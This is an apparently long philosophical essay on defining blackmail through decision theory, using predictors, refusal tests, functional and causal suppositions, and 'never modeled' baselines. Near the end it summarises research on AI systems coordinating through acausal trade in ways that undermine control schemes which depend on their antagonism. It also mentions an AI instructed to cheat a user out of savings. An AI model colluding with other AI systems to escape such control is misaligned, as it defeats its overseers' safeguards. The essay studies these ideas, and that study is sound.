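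Then the Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, and the Baron hurries to a shop to buy the right one so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it himself, the purchase makes sense only if she pays, and she would prefer to buy it from the shop. All three conditions hold, though he is only reselling something at a profit. They also seem to hold when he cancels a donation that would have included the sandal, and when he pays a god to make a replacement, which leaves the god too busy to make one for her. Next he arranges for his prize kangaroo to die unless he gets 20 pieces of silver, having spent 19.98. He then works out that the whole business has cost him at least 200. That money is already gone and doesn't change his position, yet asking for 20 pieces now looks much less like blackmail. The story ends without settling what counts as blackmail.

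Using the response function doesn't fix this definition. The Baron buys the sandal if he predicts that the Countess would buy it from him and otherwise leaves it in the shop, so the purchase, like his instructions to the Acolyte, is in B(pay) but not in B(refuse). The definition therefore doesn't capture what people mean by "blackmail", but it still gives the Countess sound advice, because if she would refuse and the Baron never errs, she can buy the sandal in the shop at the ordinary price.

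The two aims also diverge in the other direction. A reader of Armstrong's posts imagined a Baron who tells the Countess, truthfully, that a tabloid has offered $100,000 for her letters and that she may have them for $50,000. He would sell them to the tabloid if he expected her to refuse, so publication is in B(refuse), and she should pay if keeping her secrets is worth more than $50,000 to her, even though most people would call his offer blackmail. The same reader added a Baronet who would have to pay to get the letters he holds published, and thought that the Countess should commit to rejecting his offers.

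### The repaired test

To handle the XOR letter and the bluffer, the condition needs a further clause saying that the target should pay only if payment averts a harm. The clause should test this by comparing a target that would pay with one that would refuse, when the predictor is right about both. If it counted only harms that handing over money now would stop, the target would no longer pay Omega, whose coin has already landed, and the hitchhiker would no longer pay the driver who has already brought her to the city. In these cases the benefit comes from the predictor's having foreseen payment.

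Once the clause has this form, the condition on B(pay) is unnecessary. If B(refuse) leads to no harm, payment averts nothing, so the target refuses without checking B(pay). Keeping the old condition can even cause harm. Suppose a predictor burns down the houses of people she expects to refuse, but only threatens to break a window of those she expects to pay. The threat to the window appears only in B(pay), so under the old condition the target refuses and loses its house.

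The best repair reverses the default, so that the target refuses unless it has a specific reason to pay:

*Pay if a correct forecast of refusal would lead to a loss that a correct forecast of payment prevents, and that loss is greater than the payment. Otherwise refuse.*

Let L(refuse) and L(pay) be the losses under each policy, excluding the payment itself, and let m be the price multiplied by the probability that a payer has to pay it. The target pays if L(refuse) − L(pay) is greater than m. Missing a gift counts as a loss, so the rule also covers Omega. If chance is involved, all the amounts are averages calculated before the target learns the outcome.

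| Case, with a predictor who never errs | L(refuse) | L(pay) | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| Program started against everyone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, e = 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $990 | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | $5,000 | $0 | $50 | Pay |
| Hitchhiker in the desert | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Pay |

The repaired test also corrects the original test's answer when Omega offers only $50 on heads. L(refuse) falls to $25, which is less than m, so the target refuses.

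The inequality is the comparison of V(pay) with V(refuse), rearranged to separate the payment from everything else, so the repaired test relies more on calculating the values of policies than the original did. The target can still refuse without knowing the price or the size of the threat when a correct forecast of refusal would lead to no loss. But a target holding a letter that goes only to payers has to work out L(refuse) for a situation that seems not to have happened, and the result depends on how it imagines its own refusal.

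## Four ways to suppose that the target refuses

To work out what a predictor would have done after forecasting refusal, we have to imagine a world that differs from the actual one and choose where it differs. We could change either her forecast or the target's policy. This choice is easy to miss if the predictor never errs, because the two always match, but a blackmailer who sometimes errs can forecast one policy when the target has another.

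Suppose the blackmailer cannot read minds or source code. She has a program like the one in mechanical blackmail, except that publication would cost her and the target $5,000 each, and she again asks for $1,000. She keeps a record of how people in different occupations have answered such letters, and 90% of dentists paid. From a hundred dentists she can expect $90,000 in payments and $50,000 in losses, so threatening dentists is profitable. Threatening people in any occupation is profitable only if more than five in six of them pay. She therefore predicts that everyone in an occupation above that threshold will pay and that everyone else will refuse, and she starts the program only against people she expects to pay. The target is a dentist who knows all this.

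This kind of prediction needs no special powers. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) shows how to predict choices in Newcomb's problem by sorting people into categories and recording how often each category takes only the opaque box. In one of his examples, 5% of people in a large category and 55% of people in a small one take only that box. The predictor can then be right about 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take two.

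Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed. Afterward, the experimenters found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices correctly about 70% of the time, though Neal notes that they probably overestimated its accuracy because they chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

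### Changing only the forecast

On a literal reading, the refusal test changes only the blackmailer's forecast. We imagine that her notes list this dentist as someone who would refuse, and we keep everything else the same, including the 90% record. The blackmailer starts no program against anyone she expects to refuse, so the harm disappears and, according to the test, the dentist should refuse.

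A dentist who takes this advice loses $5,000 instead of the $1,000 he would have lost by paying. His refusal does not put "would refuse" in the blackmailer's notes. She looks up dentists, finds that 90% pay, and starts the program. The supposition is correct about the blackmailer, since she would have spared anyone she expected to refuse. But it is bad advice for a target who cannot make her expect him to refuse.

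The repaired test has the same flaw. Apart from the payment itself, the dentist loses nothing whether the blackmailer correctly forecasts payment or refusal, so under the test he should refuse to pay the $1,000. But this blackmailer never correctly forecasts a dentist's refusal. The comparison is useful only if refusing would have changed the forecast, and decision theorists disagree about how to suppose that it would.

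### Changing the algorithm's output

Yudkowsky and Soares write the main theories of choice as three ways of calculating an action's expected value. In each, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value. V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and F is the agent's decision function.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Evidential | E(V given x and Act = *a*) |
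| Causal | E(V given x and do(Act = *a*)) |
| Functional | E(V given do(F(x) = *a*)) |

An evidential agent assumes it has learned that its act is *a* and revises all its other beliefs to fit. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, instead sets one variable, recalculates whatever is downstream of it, and leaves everything else as it was. A causal agent applies "do" to its physical act. A functional agent applies it to the output of its decision function, so anyone else's calculation of the same function changes too. In the functional formula, x appears only as the input to the function, so receiving a letter does not rule out the worlds without one.

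For the dentist, the result depends on who else is using his decision function. If the other dentists pay because they are frightened, or because their lawyers tell them to, a different output from his function would not have changed what they did. The record would still show 90%, and the program would still start. Refusing costs $5,000 and paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent pays.

Now suppose the other dentists pay because each of them follows the same reasoning as the target. If that reasoning had led to refusal, they would have refused too. There would be few or no payers on record, and the blackmailer would leave dentists alone. So the functional agent refuses.

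The dentist needs only a few like-minded colleagues for refusal to prevent the letter. If seven dentists in a hundred pay for the target's reasons, their refusal would cut the share of payers from 90% to 83%, just below the five in six that the blackmailer requires. With six such dentists, the share would be 84% and the blackmailer would still send the letter. So the dentist's choice depends on how a few strangers decide, and he has little chance of finding that out.

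### Taking refusal as evidence

An evidential agent considers what he could infer about the forecast from his own refusal. If he already knows his occupation, the record and the blackmailer's rule, he can infer nothing more from refusing. Neal shows the same for Newcomb's problem. Once you know your category and how the predictor treats it, the chance that the opaque box is full is the same whether you take one box or two.

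He illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game-show oracle named Cassandra. Cassandra's only question to a contestant is whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Even an evidential agent would then take both boxes.

For the same reason, an evidential dentist pays, even if his colleagues reason exactly as he does. He already knows from the record what they did, so his own choice gives him no further evidence about it. A functional agent instead supposes that if he refused, the record would have been different.

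When the target does not know his category, his policy is again evidence about whether he will be threatened. Suppose the blackmailer sorts people by a gene variant that half the population carries. She threatens only carriers, because 90% of them pay, compared with 10% of non-carriers. The target has not been tested, and he chooses his policy before any letter could arrive. Nine in ten payers are carriers, so a payer expects to lose 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. Only one in ten refusers is a carrier, so a refuser expects to lose 0.1 × $5,000 = $500, and the evidential agent therefore refuses.

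But his decision doesn't change his genes. He has an even chance of carrying the variant whether he pays or refuses, so paying costs him $500 on average and refusing costs $2,500. Refusing seems better only because it is evidence that he is in the more fortunate group.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, to make the same complaint about evidential decision theory. In this imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. An evidential agent gives up smoking, although this cannot protect her. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not result from a prediction of her decision. The dentist's case lies between the lesion and a predictor who studies the target, because the record reflects other people's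 decisions but not the target's.

An evidential agent who receives a letter loses any reassurance he had. Only carriers receive one, so he learns that he is a carrier, and then he pays. What he knows about himself can also weaken the correlation before a letter arrives. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall and ignores a trait that one person in five has. If you have that trait and don't know how it affects people's choices, you should put the chance that she is right about you at only about 56%.

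### Possibly being the copy

dxu argued that if the blackmailer predicts the target's response by simulating the target, whoever is reading the letter may be the simulated copy. Even an agent who follows causal decision theory can then have a reason to refuse, because a copy's refusal causes the blackmailer to forecast refusal.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea can go. ("CDT" is causal decision theory, and "anthropics" here concerns what you should believe about who or where you are.) Someone facing Newcomb's boxes who thinks it equally likely that she is the simulated copy gains $1,000,000 for her real self by taking one box if she is the copy, and gives up $1,000 if she is not. On average, taking one box is better by

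0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Neal reaches the same verdict for nearly perfect predictors. He argues that they could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts, and that a causal reasoner who might be the simulation should take one box. If the predictor uses categories instead, he recommends taking both boxes.

The chance of being the copy is a weaker reason to refuse in blackmail. In mechanical blackmail, a causal agent who expected its counterpart to pay had to be more than 99.9% sure of being the copy before refusing. The dentist, who has less to lose, would have to be more than 80% sure. The calculation changes if he expects his counterpart to refuse. A blackmailer whose simulations are always right never writes to a real target who would refuse, so a dentist who is sure his counterpart would refuse can conclude from the letter that he is the copy. He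 then refuses, because if he paid, the blackmailer would send a letter to the real dentist, who would refuse and lose $5,000.

His reasoning therefore supports whichever answer he expects to give. This fits Cooper and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about being a copy can settle on the policy that is best ex ante, though that need not be the only policy the agent can settle on.

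None of this helps the dentist, because his blackmailer looked up a number and did not simulate him. Cooper and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which an agent identifies with any prediction that is bound to match his act, whether or not anyone runs a simulation. They extend it to a predictor who is right 75% of the time by imagining that she tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. The agent's chance of being the simulation is then a quarter or a third, depending on how one assigns probabilities to someone who may face the same choice more than once. Either is enough for a causal agent to take one box. But this reasoning works only if the forecast varies with the agent's own policy, and the dentist's forecast is the same whatever he does.

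This approach can fail even when the blackmailer studies the target closely. Suppose she can see his exact chance of paying and writes whenever it is above five in six. Her chance of writing then jumps at that point instead of changing gradually. Cooper and colleagues need her chance of writing to depend continuously on his chance of paying. They show that when it jumps, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs about being a copy will always make the best policy available to a causal agent.

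They also explain how the simulation account differs from functional decision theory. In the simulation account, the person reading the letter controls either the forecast or the payment, but never both, while in functional decision theory one output determines both.

| What we suppose | Other dentists pay for reasons of their own | Other dentists pay by the target's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
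| The forecast alone is different | No threat: refuse | No threat: refuse |
| The algorithm's output is different | Threat remains: pay | No threat: refuse |
| The target learns that he refuses, and knows the record | Threat remains: pay | Threat remains: pay |
| The target may be a simulated copy | No copy exists: pay | No copy exists: pay |

When the other dentists act for their own reasons, paying is clearly better, and only supposing that the forecast alone changes gives the wrong answer. When they share the target's reasoning, the functional agent refuses, and whether he is right depends on an unfinished part of his theory.

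### What follows from a false statement about an algorithm

The functional agent imagines that a procedure which in fact ends in "pay" ends in "refuse". Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would do this with a "true" operator, which would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and return the world as it would be if the sentence held. One could then ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are unproved claims about numbers). They say it is not clear how to define such an operator. Their formula instead uses Pearl's "do" and assumes a graph showing what else would change with the function's output.

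Causal decision theory needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to work out causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. What the dentist should do depends on where we draw the arrows. If we draw them from his decision function to seven colleagues in a hundred, he should refuse, and if we draw them to six, he should pay.

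Schwarz doubts that the supposition makes sense, partly because of how supposing works in proofs by contradiction. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, however absurd, and conclude that the supposition was false. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we suppose in this way that the procedure ended in refusal, it follows that the blackmailer would have left the dentist alone, and also that she would have sent him ten letters.

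He also thinks the supposition would make the agent's beliefs incoherent. The agent would presumably still be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which rule out the supposition, and being certain of the axioms but not of what they entail breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, but that theorem assumes that suppositions keep beliefs coherent.

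Schwarz also worries about what stays fixed when we suppose that the target refuses. Imagine that the dentist's procedure pays blackmailers and keeps promises. If supposing that it refuses blackmailers also means supposing that it stops keeping promises, the dentist may end up paying a blackmailer because of the benefits of keeping his word to somebody else.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how a predictor's forecast would change, which people seem to manage. The comparison with mathematicians is fair while the agent is still deliberating and doesn't know what his procedure will output. It is weaker once he has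 finished, because he then knows that his procedure did not end in refusal, whereas nobody knows whether the conjecture is false. People's success with ordinary predictions also doesn't settle how many arrows to draw in the dentist's graph.

### A different kind of agent

Schwarz suggests that the target suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which involves nothing impossible. Some possible agents refuse blackmail, and whether they follow functional decision theory doesn't matter. Against a blackmailer who reads source code, this supposition gives the same answer as functional decision theory, because if the target were a refuser, she would have seen that in his code. Against the blackmailer with the record, one more refusing dentist would hardly change the 90%, so the target pays, even if his colleagues reason as he does.

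The two suppositions also differ in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not have had you. You would rather exist miserably than not exist, so the theory recommends having children. If you instead suppose only that you are the kind of person who doesn't have children, your father's choice stays as it was, and you can live happily without them. The father corresponds to the like-minded dentists, whose past choices would change along with the target's.

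Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered and rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines deciding by a different function. They argue that the predictor has predicted the function the agent actually uses. To make the prediction match the imagined function, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted the actual function predicted it as if it behaved like the imagined one, which brings back the original difficulty. Their objection is strong when the predictor studied the procedure in general, perhaps without ever examining this agent. It is weaker when she examined the agent himself, because if he had used a different procedure, she would have examined that one.

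Schwarz's supposition leaves open why the target is a refuser. If he is simply braver than his colleagues, the record stays at 90%. If dental schools taught their students to refuse blackmailers, he would be a refuser, but so would most of his colleagues, and the letters would stop. Both are ordinary possibilities, and the sentence "I am the kind of agent who refuses" does not specify which one to suppose.

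More recent work also relies on ordinary possibilities. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses structural equations, a standard tool that expresses each variable as a function of its causes. It proposes a "personal decision theory", on which agents maximise their own counterfactual utility as they subjectively model it. It compares decision theories by what would happen if someone made a whole population follow each one, for instance through education. Personal decision theory performs best under certain assumptions.

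That standard is close to the dental-school version of the supposition. If every dentist had learned to refuse before the blackmailer compiled her record, she would have had no reason to write to any of them. But a single dentist who chooses after the record is complete cannot make the rest of his profession refuse, and he still saves $4,000 by paying.

### Once the demand has come

Nesov raised a more general difficulty in a 2010 forum post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. People treat some outcome as the default, meaning what happens if the other party does nothing. Blackmail leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default, while an ordinary bargain offers something better than the default. But once someone has made a demand, the target knows that the default did not happen, and Nesov asked why the default should then have any special status.

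In the comments he argued that the outcome in which nobody made a demand is counterfactual, but so is the one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the god of a parody religion, gives you $1,000. If all we know about the default is that it didn't happen, we could just as well measure every offer against the monster's gift.

One reader answered that a convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the blackmail, but no commitment of yours would have brought the monster into existence. The same reader suggested imagining the world just before the demand and making the smallest change that stops the other party from getting in touch. Nesov replied that this is how people reason informally, and asked why worlds that the target knows to be unreal should affect its choice.

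The answer about commitment distinguishes the monster from the missing letter when the blackmailer studies her target. It helps the dentist less, because the blackmailer would still have looked up his occupation and started the program if he had privately committed himself to refusing. To know which unreal outcomes a commitment would have produced, he needs to know what the forecast depends on, and the four suppositions differ on that.

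Nesov then guessed at a definition that needs no default. He proposed that you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation were not happening and the right acts are those that make it as improbable as possible. In counterfactual mugging, you give up money in the actual world to make other possible worlds better, whereas in blackmail you give it up to make those worlds more probable. A reader objected that the definition also fits the blackmailer, since someone who threatens to set off nuclear weapons that would kill both sides is also committing himself to a terrible outcome to make it less likely. The definition may also be too narrow. If the other dentists pay for reasons of their own, refusing doesn't make the letter less probable, so by this definition the dentist isn't being blackmailed.

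## What "never modeled" could mean

Suppose a blackmailer sorts people by occupation and threatens a dentist, knowing nothing about him except his job. In one sense she has never modeled him. If he pays, he is as well off as any other stranger who pays her, so on that reading paying satisfies the "no worse off" criterion. To protect him from her, the criterion must compare his situation with a world that differs in more than what she knows about him individually.

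Writers on blackmail, coercion and bargaining have proposed several such worlds, which can differ widely even when there is no blackmailer. For example, a firm can gain $500 by dumping waste in a river, which would cost the target, who lives downstream, $2,000. The firm offers to stop for $800. A target who pays loses $800, and one who refuses loses $2,000. Whether the payer is "no worse off" depends on which world is used for comparison.

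### A predictor who knows only the averages

Read literally, "never modeled" means that the predictor has no information about this target and acts on its prior about strangers in general. Suppose the firm makes its offer to everyone downstream without studying anyone. A stranger who pays loses $800, the same amount a studied target would lose by paying, so paying satisfies the guarantee.

With a blackmailer, this prior baseline depends on how often other people pay. Given the amounts in the dentist's case, she threatens strangers only if more than five in six of them pay. If nine in ten people pay, then paying her $1,000 satisfies the guarantee, because a stranger who pays loses just as much. If only eight in ten pay, the same payment violates it, because she would have left a stranger alone.

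The baseline also depends on how the stranger would respond. Where most people pay, a stranger who refuses loses $5,000. A refuser whom the blackmailer has modeled accurately loses nothing, so he is better off for having been modeled.

### A target that does not respond to incentives

In a comment on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, the LessWrong user MBlume proposed asking what the other party would do if it did not see you as someone who responds to incentives. The blackmailer would gain nothing by threatening such a person, so she would leave the dentist alone. A dentist who pays is therefore $1,000 worse off than in this baseline. The firm would still dump its waste, because dumping earns it $500 regardless of who lives downstream. The target would lose $2,000, so paying leaves it $1,200 better off than in the baseline.

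Another commenter, Larks, had imagined pulling a drowning child out of a pond only in return for $1,000. MBlume guessed that Larks would simply save the child if payment were impossible, which makes the demand blackmail. Clippy, an imaginary machine that cares only about paperclips, would let the child drown, so the same demand from Clippy would be an offer to trade.

One participant objected that nobody had defined an agent that can't respond to incentives. Nesov asked which action counts as not responding, since you might give away $1,000 by default. The answer affects the baseline. If the firm believed that $800 would arrive whatever it did, it would take the money and still dump the waste, and the target would lose $2,800.

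The natural choice of baseline is a target that never pays. What happens to that target is nearly the same as what follows a forecast of refusal, so checking the guarantee means comparing a payer with a refuser, as the repaired refusal test already does. The two outcomes can still differ when the predictor punishes refusal as a lesson to others. A protection racket might smash the windows of a shopkeeper who chooses not to pay but spare one who is in a coma, because punishing him would teach his neighbours nothing.

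MBlume also noticed a way around this baseline. Someone who came to enjoy causing harm would harm unresponsive people too, so his threats would look like offers. MBlume's reply was that he would not have made himself cruel if he hadn't expected people to respond to incentives. The baseline therefore has to be set before the change. Suppose the firm used to dispose of its waste safely at no cost, and cancelled the arrangement only so that it could charge its neighbours for not dumping. If it had thought them unresponsive, it would have kept the arrangement, so the baseline is a clean river. To work this out, the target needs to know why the firm changed, which is harder to discover than what it would do now.

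### A world without the target

If nobody lived downstream, the waste would hurt no one. A target that pays is $800 worse off than if it were absent, and a target that refuses is $2,000 worse off. Neither policy satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee can't help the target choose, even though paying is clearly better.

The philosopher David Gauthier used a baseline of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from bargaining among self-interested people. Before they bargain, they must observe the Lockean proviso, which roughly forbids worsening anyone's situation except to avoid worsening your own. For Gauthier, you worsen someone's situation if you leave him with less than he would have had without any interaction with you, which is much the same as if you had not existed. The blackmailer breaks this rule, since she could leave the dentist alone without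 making herself worse off.

The firm is a harder case. Without the firm, the target would have a clean river. Without the target, the firm would dump its waste and be $500 richer, so stopping without payment would leave it worse off, and the exception seems to allow it to continue. They cannot both have what they would have had alone, because that would require a combined gain of $500. The best combined result available is zero, when the firm stops, and a payment would only move money between them.

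David Zimmerman applied a similar comparison to offers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains. An employer prevents anyone from building the boats that would let a destitute islander leave, then offers her work for a pittance. Taking the job leaves her better off than having no offer. But Zimmerman calls the offer coercive if the job leaves her worse off than she could have been on the mainland without the employer's interference.

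In *Rejoinder to Wysocki and Dominiak on Blackmail Law*, Block summarises an argument that a blackmail victim who pays gains relatively, because he values his secret more than the money, but loses absolutely, because he would have been better off if the blackmailer had disappeared or never made the demand. For someone who merely has a secret to sell, disappearing and staying silent usually have the same result. For the firm, the results differ by $2,000. If it disappeared, the river would be clean, but if it only kept quiet about its offer, it would dump the waste.

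### A world without the demand

Armstrong chose the second comparison in the later post where he discussed extorting fair treatment. He described extortion as a tree of choices. The extorter either lets the default happen or makes a threat. After a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down.

The tree describes extortion only if surrender is the extorter's best outcome and carrying out the threat is worse for him than either backing down or the default. For the victim, both surrender and the carried-out threat must be worse than the default. Armstrong added the condition on the carried-out threat because ordinary negotiators also make threats, usually to walk away from the deal.

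The firm's offer doesn't qualify. Without an offer, the firm would dump in the river, so the target prefers paying to the default. Even if the default were a clean river, the offer would fail because the tree requires the "threat" to be costly to carry out, and the firm would gain $500 by dumping.

Armstrong's main difficulty was that people disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought it allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Armstrong also imagined two people bargaining over food and water who will both die unless they trade. It's unclear whether their deaths can be the default when neither would ever let that happen.

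In another of his examples, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures at a high price, which is plainly blackmail. In a second version, the couple happens to be in the background of a picture of someone else, and he charges them to suppress it. In a third, he chooses to work where such couples tend to meet. In the last, he doesn't choose the location for that reason, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those who work near such couples remain.

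No photographer in the last version needs to have thought about what couples will pay, so each can truthfully deny having modeled anyone. But they are in business because couples pay. Removing one photographer's expectations would change nothing, but if couples never paid, these photographers would have gone out of business too.

The no-demand baseline also has trouble with ordinary bills. Suppose a month's electricity is worth $300 to a customer and the company charges $100. If we remove the bill but leave the supply on, she gets $300, so paying leaves her $100 worse off than if nobody had asked. But the company would cut off anyone it thought unable to respond to a bill. The table compares the results of paying with all four baselines, assuming each predictor makes the same demand of strangers.

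| Demand | Result of paying | Predictor acts on a prior | Target seen as unresponsive | Target absent | No demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm asks $800 to stop dumping | −$800 | −$800 | −$2,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Blackmailer asks $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Company charges $100 for power | +$200 | +$200 | $0 | $0 | +$300 |

With the prior baseline, paying satisfies the guarantee in all three cases. With the unresponsive baseline, only paying the blackmailer violates it, which is probably what most people would want. With the absence baseline, paying the firm also violates it, and with the no-demand baseline, paying violates it in all three cases, including the electricity company's.

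### What the target had reason to expect

Robert Nozick raised a related problem in "Coercion" (1969). He held that a threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all three adjectives can refer to either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

In Nozick's example, an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him today's beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave expected the beating anyway, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When these two courses of events differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

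Nozick's rule doesn't always select the moral course of events. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes his case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Nozick supposed that the dealer morally should supply no drug at all, and by that standard the addict still gains something he had no right to expect. But Nozick counted the proposal as a threat because the addict was used to paying only $20.

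Every version of the never-modeled baseline is set by what would happen, whether or not it should. An owner who thought his slave could not respond to incentives would presumably go on beating him. A slave who does the task to avoid the beating is therefore better off than the baseline, and the guarantee holds. Under the refusal test he should also comply, because an owner who predicted refusal would still beat him. That may be sound advice, but "no worse off" describes his position poorly, because the baseline already includes the wrong done to him.

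A commenter in Nesov's thread suggested comparing the target's expected results just before and just after the demand arrives. This comparison has the same weakness. If the dentist already knows that a blackmailer writes to everyone in his profession, he learns almost nothing new from her letter, so by this measure he hardly loses.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline for another reason. In his example, described in the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Michael Gorr instead wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case, not only those where the usual and the moral course of events differ. Since customers would prefer free electricity, cutting off someone who doesn't pay would then count as a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer compared the recipient's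 position with what it ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer threatens to violate the recipient's rights. A baseline built on rights would classify the slave owner as coercive but not the electricity company, but it requires a theory of rights, which cannot be derived from a forecast.

### When the guarantee and the refusal test disagree

The earlier blackmailer threatens strangers because 90% of people pay. Suppose she now studies this target and predicts his response without error. If he would pay, he loses $1,000, the same as a payer she hadn't studied, so paying meets the guarantee under the prior baseline. But she would not have started the program if she had predicted refusal, so he should refuse under the refusal test, and he then loses nothing.

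Refusing also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee permits both policies, although one costs $1,000 more than the other. It sets a minimum, which is low where strangers fare badly.

The opposite happens when a threatener ignores strangers but harms everyone it has modeled unless they pay. Under the refusal test, the target should pay. Paying leaves the target worse off than a stranger, but refusing would be even worse, so neither policy meets the guarantee.

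The guarantee can help the target choose only when some policies satisfy it and others don't. Under the unresponsive baseline, refusing the blackmailer satisfies it and paying does not. But that baseline is nearly the same as the forecast of refusal that the test already uses, so the guarantee adds little in this case.

### Before and after the coin lands

In counterfactual mugging, whether the guarantee holds depends on when we apply it. Suppose an Omega that had never modeled the target would leave it alone, so the baseline is zero. Before the toss, a target that would pay if asked is $4,950 above the baseline on average. After the coin lands tails and the target pays, it is $100 below.

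The guarantee constrains policies, which favours judging it before the coin is tossed. Requiring the target to be no worse off after every toss would forbid paying Omega. It would also forbid buying insurance, since a householder whose house doesn't burn down is worse off than if she had never met the insurer. A target with no tolerance for losses might still want the stricter version, but would have to give up the expected gain of $4,950.

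The comparison is more complicated if Omega acts on a prior, for example by assuming that strangers would pay and therefore giving them $10,000 on heads. A stranger who would refuse on tails then expects 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. An accurately modeled target expects $4,950 if it pays and gets nothing if it refuses. If the target may change its policy in the imagined world where it was never modeled, neither policy meets the guarantee. If it must keep its actual policy, paying meets the guarantee exactly.

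### Rewarding an agent only for what it adds

Armstrong used another baseline when he looked for a way to stop AI systems from trading acausally, which could undermine some ideas for controlling them that rely on their being antagonistic to each other. In *Acausal trade barriers*, two machines cannot affect each other. Clippy cares only about paperclips, and Stapley cares only about staples. Each can cooperate by making ten of the items the other values, or defect by making one of the items it values itself. They cooperate because they reason identically, so either both cooperate and get ten each or both defect and get one each.

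Armstrong then supposed that an almost certain event X switches Clippy on, and replaced its utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | not X).

The subtracted term is the expected number of paperclips if nobody had switched Clippy on. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy is running, so a cooperating Stapley makes ten paperclips either way. If both cooperate, Clippy's new utility is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, it is 1 − 0 = 1, because Clippy's one paperclip would not exist without it. After the same change to Stapley, both machines defect.

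This baseline removes the agent but keeps the other party's model of it, which is the reverse of the never-modeled baseline. The difference matters for threats. Suppose a distant threatener will destroy ten paperclips unless it predicts that Clippy would make staples for it, and will carry out the threat even if doing so leaves it worse off. With its original utility, Clippy complies, because complying gives it zero and refusing gives it 1 − 10 = −9. With the new utility, Clippy refuses, because complying is worth zero and refusing is worth −9 − (−10) = 1. The −10 is subtracted because the threatener would have destroyed the paperclips even if nobody had switched Clippy on.

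The same subtraction that makes Clippy immune to distant threats also makes it give up distant trades. Clippy loses nine paperclips by defecting against Stapley and nine by refusing the threatener. Armstrong's proposal changes what the agent wants, so it does not show that refusing serves the agent's original aims.

Commenters also warned that the method may fail if the distant party can check whether the agent exists. One worried that an agent might replace other paperclip makers with copies of itself, so that more of the paperclips counted as its own work. In a later post, Armstrong added that an agent might suspect it is inside a simulation. If it were, the event that switches it on would also be simulated, and the agent would have reason to please whoever was running the simulation. He suggested giving less weight to unrealistic worlds, and accepted that this would turn out badly if the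 agent really were in a simulation.

### The same game without a predictor

We can also interpret "never modeled" by comparing a game in which one player can predict the other with the same game without prediction. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a similar comparison for threats, based on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only his own. In this proposal, a player who can make threats is "too pushy" if he is better off than in the equilibrium without threats and the other player is worse off. The commenter had no answer for games with several equilibria.

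That gap affects the baseline for blackmail. If the blackmailer can't predict the target, in one equilibrium she threatens and he pays, so the baseline is a loss of $1,000. In another, she leaves him alone because he would refuse, so the baseline is no loss.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes her savings and the $50,000 profit. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and declines, so neither gains anything.

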